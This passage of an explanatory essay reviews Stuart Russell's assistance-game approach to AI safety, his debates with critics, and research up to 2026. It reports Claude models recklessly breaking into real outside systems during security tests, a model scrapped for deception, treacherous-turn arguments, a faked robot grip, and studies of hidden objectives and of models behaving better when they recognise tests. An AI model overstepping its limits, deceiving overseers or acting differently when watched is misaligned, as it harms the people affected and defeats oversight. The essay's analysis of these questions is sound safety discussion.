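Russell told 80,000 Hours that the three principles are not enough to guarantee safety. He said nobody can yet prove that software built on them would stay safe when copied onto a hundred million chips, each far more powerful than today's supercomputers. He also doesn't think his approach is the only way to solve the problem.

Russell pointed to a loophole in the mathematics. The usual models treat the machine's program as separate from the world. The program receives information and acts on the world, but its actions never change the program. A real machine is part of the world, so it could alter its own program in ways the model leaves out, such as persuading a person to change its wiring or replace a chip. A proof about the original program might not apply to the altered one. He compared this to cryptography, where a code can be mathematically unbreakable and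 a spy can still read the message by bouncing a laser off the window of the room where someone is typing it.

### Whose preferences?

The games described so far involve one human. With several, Russell's first principle doesn't determine what the machine should do, and people may have a reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies a classic result from voting theory to a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations. If the demonstrations' own effects matter little compared with what the robot does later, a deterministic rule gives everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do only if it allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide. People have less reason to mislead the robot when doing so has bad consequences for them, for example when they have to live with the results of their own demonstrations.

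Giving everyone a personal machine wouldn't solve this, because it would favour people who care little about others. A machine that weighed everyone's welfare equally might leave its owner to help people in Somalia, so few customers would buy one.

Animals count in Russell's scheme only as far as people care about them. He thinks people give animals too little weight, but he finds it illogical to want a machine that does what its makers don't want. He hopes AI will help people notice where their actions, such as factory farming, conflict with their own long-term preferences. The scheme offers animals little protection if people turn out, on reflection, to be indifferent to them.

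Russell also worries about enfeeblement, the loss of skills and purpose. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly because they had to. In principle, a machine that understood human preferences would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. Wiblin doubted that people would keep supervising machines that did everything better, and Russell said he had no solution. He suggested decades of research into care, teaching and other interpersonal work, which he thinks will still need humans.

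### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A human player builds a house in a world resembling the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. They share a score, which goes up a point when either player correctly places or removes a block and down a point when either makes a mistake.

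PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this because most of the assistant's guesses were wrong early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next move. A search algorithm adapted from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, then uses these predictions to plan.

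The team compared it with assistants that they trained to imitate people, using a simulated human as the partner:

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Human's building actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to predict human builders | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also trained to imitate an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated experts and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed the rest.

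This is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful helpers on a problem far larger than earlier ones. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the assistant had no off switch. The researchers also didn't compare the assistant with one fully trained on people's ratings, the method behind most chatbots, because that method was hard to apply to the game. Carey's objection applies too, because the assistant depended on a good model of human players. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a similar way, for instance on programming tasks in which the assistant can't see the tests its code must pass.

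Two theory papers from July 2026 give guarantees under narrower conditions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds. Its algorithms run efficiently, and over time the pair earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture about computation is false. But the human has to follow a prescribed algorithm, and the assistant sees the reward after every round, which a real assistant often couldn't. The human's preferences may change between rounds, but not in response to what the assistant does, so the guarantee doesn't cover the kind of influence Russell fears from recommendation algorithms.

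Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, examined cases in which a single action can reveal the goal. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and have two left to place. She wants both beside the stack, but the robot thinks it more likely that she wants one beside it and one on top. Putting a block beside the stack fits both plans, so a robot that assumes she acts as if she were alone, and that initially gave her real goal less than a one-in-three chance, still puts the last block on top. If she puts her block on top, the robot puts its own beside the stack, so neither move stops it from building the wrong shape.

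A robot does better if it reasons about why she chose that block. If she had wanted a block on top, she could have made this clear by putting one there, so a block at the side must mean she wants the other shape. The result requires the human to be fully rational and to lose nothing by signaling, and it was tested only on this two-goal task.

### Has everyone changed their mind?

In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell predicted that nobody would announce that they had converted to his view. He said that within a few years everyone would claim they had never believed in fixed objectives.

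OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) gives Russell some support. The Model Spec publicly describes how OpenAI's models should behave, and the new version makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Within limits OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of it. This is close to Russell's view that an order is evidence about preferences, not a complete statement of them.

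But instructing a machine in writing to serve human intent doesn't make it represent its uncertainty about that intent. Russell's robot keeps a probability for each thing the human might want, and it lets the human switch it off because her decision changes those probabilities. A language model trained to follow the Model Spec may ask good questions and stop when told to only because training rewarded it for doing so. If so, the off-switch theorem gives no assurance that it will still stop in situations unlike those in training. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training on people's ratings of single answers discourages clarifying questions, because a confident guess tends to score better. OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter, which might help them generalise, but this is also different from building in uncertainty about what people want.

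Nor has everyone come round: LeCun still wants people to give machines their goals.

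## Other arguments against worrying, and Russell's replies

LeCun and Pinker disagreed with Russell about how engineers would build powerful AI. Many other researchers doubt that the question needs an answer yet. Russell said he used to list and refute their arguments in his talks, but gave up when the list reached about 28. Wiblin asked him about several of the more serious ones.

### Superintelligent AI is impossible or far away

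Russell finds it odd that AI researchers say superintelligent AI is impossible, or centuries off, when their field is trying to build it. He asked Wiblin to imagine a leading cancer researcher, in charge of institutes and billions of dollars, announcing that nobody will ever cure cancer. Wiblin replied that AI researchers might expect to produce only limited but very useful tools. That removes the contradiction, since a cancer researcher can also work on better treatments without expecting a cure.

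Russell answered that the most useful tools won't stay limited. Someone who spends 20 years getting software to understand one textbook is building a general ability to read. Once it works, the software can read every textbook ever written "before lunch". He gave a similar answer to people who point out that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Calculators do only arithmetic, and he expects later systems to be superhuman across much broader areas.

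This has held up well. Language models trained to predict text can also translate, write software and do mathematics.

More fundamentally, Pinker doubted in the Future of Life Institute debate that intelligence is a single power that increases from squirrels to humans and could increase further. Russell agreed that there is no single scale. Chimpanzees beat people at remembering strings of digits, he said, but they still don't stand much chance against us.

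Russell suggested thinking about how AI progresses from board games to the real world. A Go player sees the whole board, knows all the rules and chooses from a couple of hundred possible moves on each of a couple of hundred turns. A person has about 600 muscles and can move each perhaps ten times a second, which makes 6,000 small actions a second, or a trillion in a little over five years. Much of the real world is also hidden, and nobody knows all its rules. Researchers remove the restrictions of games like Go one at a time. If they remove them all and AI still makes decisions as good as those it makes in Go, it will be superhuman in practice.

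Pinker replied that the complications that make an AI system's failures hard to predict also make superintelligence hard to achieve. People react unpredictably, and a machine can learn about the physical world only by doing experiments, which take time.

Progress since then has been uneven, roughly as this suggests. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A computer has checked every step. This makes it hard to maintain that machines are centuries away from the most difficult intellectual work. But Pinker's obstacles matter least in mathematics. A proof needs no experiments and doesn't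 depend on how anyone reacts, while a drug trial takes much the same time whoever designed the drug.

### Russell's timelines

Russell was too cautious about the speed of progress. In 2020 he told Pinker that he was reasonably confident superintelligent AI would arrive by the end of the century, while most experts expected it around the middle. He predicted that machines would understand language, at least in a simplified sense, during the 2020s, but he expected this to take a mixture of neural networks and older methods because neural networks alone would reach their limits. Pinker thought they already had, because requests for fast food other than McDonald's returned a list of McDonald's restaurants. Researchers overcame that problem mainly by making the networks much larger and training them on more text.

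In January 2026 Russell told the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that building AI at least equal to people in every respect would probably still require new ideas. His gut feeling was that there was a 25% chance of those ideas coming before the investment bubble burst. He made this guess ten months before the Riemann proof, and it was about which would happen first, not when. He also thought success would in some ways be worse than a crash, because nobody would know how to control the result. By June he was saying that humanity was losing control of the technology, according to the news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026).

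Russell's argument does not depend on advanced AI arriving soon. In *Human Compatible* he asks whether people who spotted an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start work. The comparison is a little unfair, since astronomers would know the asteroid's path, while nobody in 2019 knew what advanced AI would look like. Work done too early might have been useless, but that is a much weaker reason to wait now.

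### People will fix the problems as they appear

Pinker thinks engineers already know how to deal with dangerous technology, by testing it before they rely on it. He quoted Russell's own remark that nobody talks about "building bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means. Pinker said that avoiding idiotic mistakes is likewise part of what AI means.

Russell doubted that testing would be enough. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations, he said, and still missed an error in multiplication (the error was actually in division). Testing a superintelligent machine would be far harder, because testers would have to simulate everything it might do in the world.

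He also told Wiblin that some people object to anyone raising the problem because they expect others to solve it. He compared them to someone who comes across a terrible accident and says not to call an ambulance because somebody else is bound to. A safety culture, he said, consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, whereas at Chernobyl officials insisted that a Soviet reactor couldn't explode.

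Pinker agrees that people should look for failures in advance, but he argues that fear also does harm. In his examples, people in the 1970s worried about running out of oil when the real problem was burning too much of it, and fear of genetically modified crops has held back a useful technology. He also distrusts the argument that even a minute chance of extinction deserves attention because the loss would be enormous, since the same reasoning would justify precautions against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding toxic killer gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was wise.

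The joke answers the comparison, but it doesn't settle how much effort AI risk deserves relative to pandemics or nuclear war. Pinker's point about minute probabilities is a weaker objection, because Russell bases his case on how people design AI, not on multiplying a tiny chance by a huge loss.

Pinker and Russell both cite Chernobyl. Pinker thinks the reaction did more harm than the accident, because countries burned fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. Russell thinks the industry lost the benefits of nuclear power by ignoring the risks. He told Wiblin that the accident cut the number of new reactors from perhaps a hundred a year to three, four or five. He exaggerates the effect, since construction starts peaked at 44 in 1976, ten years before the accident, according to the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*.

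Russell and Pinker differed less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Russell told Pinker he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either work out how to make AI safe or restrict it severely. In the 1990s he had gone further and assumed that researchers would find solutions once the risks became visible, as he told Handelsblatt. By 2020 he thought this would happen only if people talked about the danger.

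Shah was more optimistic. In Wiblin's summary, he expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to correct it along the way, and researchers to fix the causes of safety problems instead of working around them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he estimated a very roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most worried about the long-term future.

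Russell took this as a prediction that the field would adopt his own approach, which isn't quite what Shah was claiming. He thought this would happen, but said that noticing a problem doesn't mean fixing it. In his view, companies had noticed the harm from social media and had only adjusted their metrics. Drug regulation took about a hundred years to go from the first catastrophes to a process that worked.

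Events in 2026 give some support to both Russell and Shah. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide this. These are the early warnings Russell predicted, and the company investigated and published them, as Shah would hope. The cases also show that ordinary testing can cause accidents.

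On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. A company slowing down despite competition is evidence against Russell's more pessimistic remarks about the industry, but the delay is small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

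OpenAI went further and scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before release because tests showed the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. "I think it's about time," Russell said. The cancellation is the best example so far of the correction Shah expected, although his argument also requires OpenAI to remove the cause of the deception, not just the signs of it.

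### People would notice if AI deceived them

The worst case for gradual correction is a machine that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist, a change often called a treacherous turn. Wiblin asked whether people wouldn't first catch less capable systems trying this and failing. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the argument on the same podcast three weeks after Russell's interview, in Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). He pointed out that a simulated robot hand had already learned to look as if it was gripping an object when it wasn't, and that children lie long before they are good at it. Even if machines got away with deception 90% of the time, he said, a world full of them would produce plenty of failed attempts.

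The arithmetic supports his argument if the attempts are independent. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being noticed, the chance that all 50 go unnoticed is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, so if they have all learned to recognise a test, 50 tests may reveal little more than one would.

Russell agreed that early failures were plausible but again doubted that people would act on them. Wiblin then asked how people who corrected a deceptive system would know whether it had stopped deceiving them or just become better at it. Russell said they couldn't know from the outside. Looking inside didn't seem promising either. He said he had seen no successful attempt to read what AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, had learned. People could follow the tree of moves it considered, but the neural network that judged each position produced only a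 number.

Researchers have since made progress on this. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which also plays chess. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the plans it chose from worse ones. They kept the patterns that were unusual in human play and that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then worked on puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles, on which all four improved. The experiment was small, but it shows that people can learn something new from the internal activity of a superhuman program.

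Ruling out a hidden goal in a model is harder than finding a chess idea in one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This supports Russell's pessimism about judging a model from the outside, though the teams knew there was something to look for.

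Wiblin's question remains the most difficult. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and they found that this explained part of the improvement. They couldn't say how large the improvement would be when the model thought nobody was watching.

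### Smarter AI will have better goals

Some people think a superintelligent machine would realise that turning the world into paperclips is stupid. The usual answer is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Russell said that people currently build AI this way. The same learning program can become very good at winning chess or very good at losing it, depending on which is rewarded. No calculation on an objective can show that it is silly, in the way that chemists can calculate a liquid's boiling point from its formula. In a culture where people played chess to lose, trying to checkmate the opponent would seem strange.

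Russell compared the hope that machines will discover the right morality to the belief that children raised without language would naturally speak Latin. He doesn't believe in an objective moral truth. If there is one, he sees no reason it should favour humans over the other species on Earth or in the galaxy.

Pinker also accepts the thesis, which he traces to David Hume's separation of reason from desire, but he uses it to argue against the risk. If intelligence doesn't determine goals, he says, a smart machine needn't want to dominate anyone. Russell agrees, but the coffee robot in his example disables the human without any such desire.

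Wiblin also suggested that developers might improve AI's goals and its capabilities together. He pointed out that most possible designs for a large aircraft would crash, but the large aircraft that companies actually build are safer than early small ones. Russell again cited Chernobyl, where precautions failed even though everyone knew that nuclear power was dangerous. "There's no guarantees when humans are involved," he said. That is true, but one disaster doesn't refute the tendency Wiblin had suggested.

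Garfinkel explained why the tendency might exist. Suppose engineers build a house-cleaning robot and reward it only for removing dust. It throws out dusty valuables and rips open the cushions. Nobody would use it, so the engineers can't sell a capable cleaning robot until they find a way to teach it what people care about. The need to solve this problem delays useful machines, so there is less reason to fear that superintelligence will arrive before engineers can give it the right goals.

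He was also suspicious of arguments based on the share of possible goals that would be dangerous. If an aircraft has 100 windows that open, only one of the 2^100 arrangements has them all shut, yet aircraft fly with them all shut. The outcome depends on how engineers choose among the possibilities. The same objection applies to the theorem by Turner and colleagues on power-seeking, which is based on a count of reward functions and doesn't account for which ones developers would pick.

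Much of this has proved true of language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes using people's ratings to teach models to do what users asked. People preferred one trained model's answers to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Russell expects market pressure to help. As Wiblin put it in his introduction, people would pay more for an assistant that learned when they like to have meetings.

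Garfinkel saw a weakness in his own argument, which he called an "unhappy valley". An AI city planner might have goals that are good enough for people to trust it but still slightly wrong. The damage from a bad city plan takes years to see, and buyers reward only the good behaviour they can observe. The Claude models that broke into outside systems fit this description fairly well, since they were capable and useful but careless about something their task left out. Garfinkel's argument gives a good reason to expect fewer absurd machines, such as paperclip maximisers, but it is less reassuring about machines whose goals are only slightly wrong.

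### Taking the risk seriously means banning research

In 2020, Russell did not want to ban AI researchers' work, though some of them thought he did. When he explained the problem to John Delaney, then a US congressman, Delaney asked what law to pass, and Russell had none to suggest. He said it made no sense to stop the industry until someone had worked out how to make AI safe.

He did support narrower rules. He wanted a regulator to test algorithms before companies released them to billions of people, somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration tests medicines. He suggested keeping reinforcement learning out of recommendation systems because he theorized that it learns to change what users want. He also wanted a law against bots posing as people, perhaps with exceptions in medicine. The European Union's AI Act now requires companies to make clear when people are talking to a machine.

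Since then he has asked for much more. In 2023 he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, and that July he told a US Senate hearing that regulators should be able to take unsafe systems off the market. In January 2026 he proposed "behavioral red lines" for AI systems, such as never copying themselves without permission and never advising terrorists on biological weapons. The following month he told the news agency AFP that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Gairola, 2026, *Stuart Russell Says AI Could Turn Humans Into Less Than A Human*).

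Handelsblatt also asked him about a letter calling for a stop to the development of general AI. Russell said he hadn't meant it as a demand for a ban, only as a call to wait until there was a way of making such AI safe that convinced scientists and had broad public support. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), which he signed, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until these same conditions are met. That amounts to a ban for as long as nobody can meet them.

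So the researchers who feared a ban had some reason to. But Russell doesn't want to stop AI research in general, and he told Handelsblatt that many of AI's benefits, such as predicting the structure of proteins, don't require general AI. Disliking the likely remedy also isn't evidence that the risk is small.

### Are the skeptics in denial?

Russell told 80,000 Hours that denying the risk is "basically a defensive reaction". He thinks that people who hear their work could help end the world grab the first argument that lets them stop thinking about it, such as "we can always just switch it off". He may well be right about some of them, but having a motive to believe something doesn't make the belief false. Pinker also doesn't build AI, so he has no career in it to defend.

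Skeptics also question their opponents' motives. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and Russell's longtime colleague at Berkeley, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He says that young employees who resign from AI companies over the danger know they will attract attention and feel virtuous. Like Russell's remark, this claim about motives is weak evidence about the danger.

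Denial also explains less than it used to about why companies keep building AI. By 2026 Russell was saying that the heads of the big AI companies understand the risk but feel trapped by pressure from investors. If he is right, convincing them of the risk wouldn't be enough to make them stop.

Wiblin asked Russell how he was most likely to be wrong, suggesting that AI might not matter much or might turn out fine. "No, I don't believe that," Russell said, and began describing the harm done by social media. Wiblin pointed out that this was a reason to think he was right, and asked again. Russell then criticised Pinker, retold his argument with LeCun and complained that people refuse to draw the obvious conclusion. He also allowed that humanity might never build general-purpose AI, though he could see no plausible obstacle.
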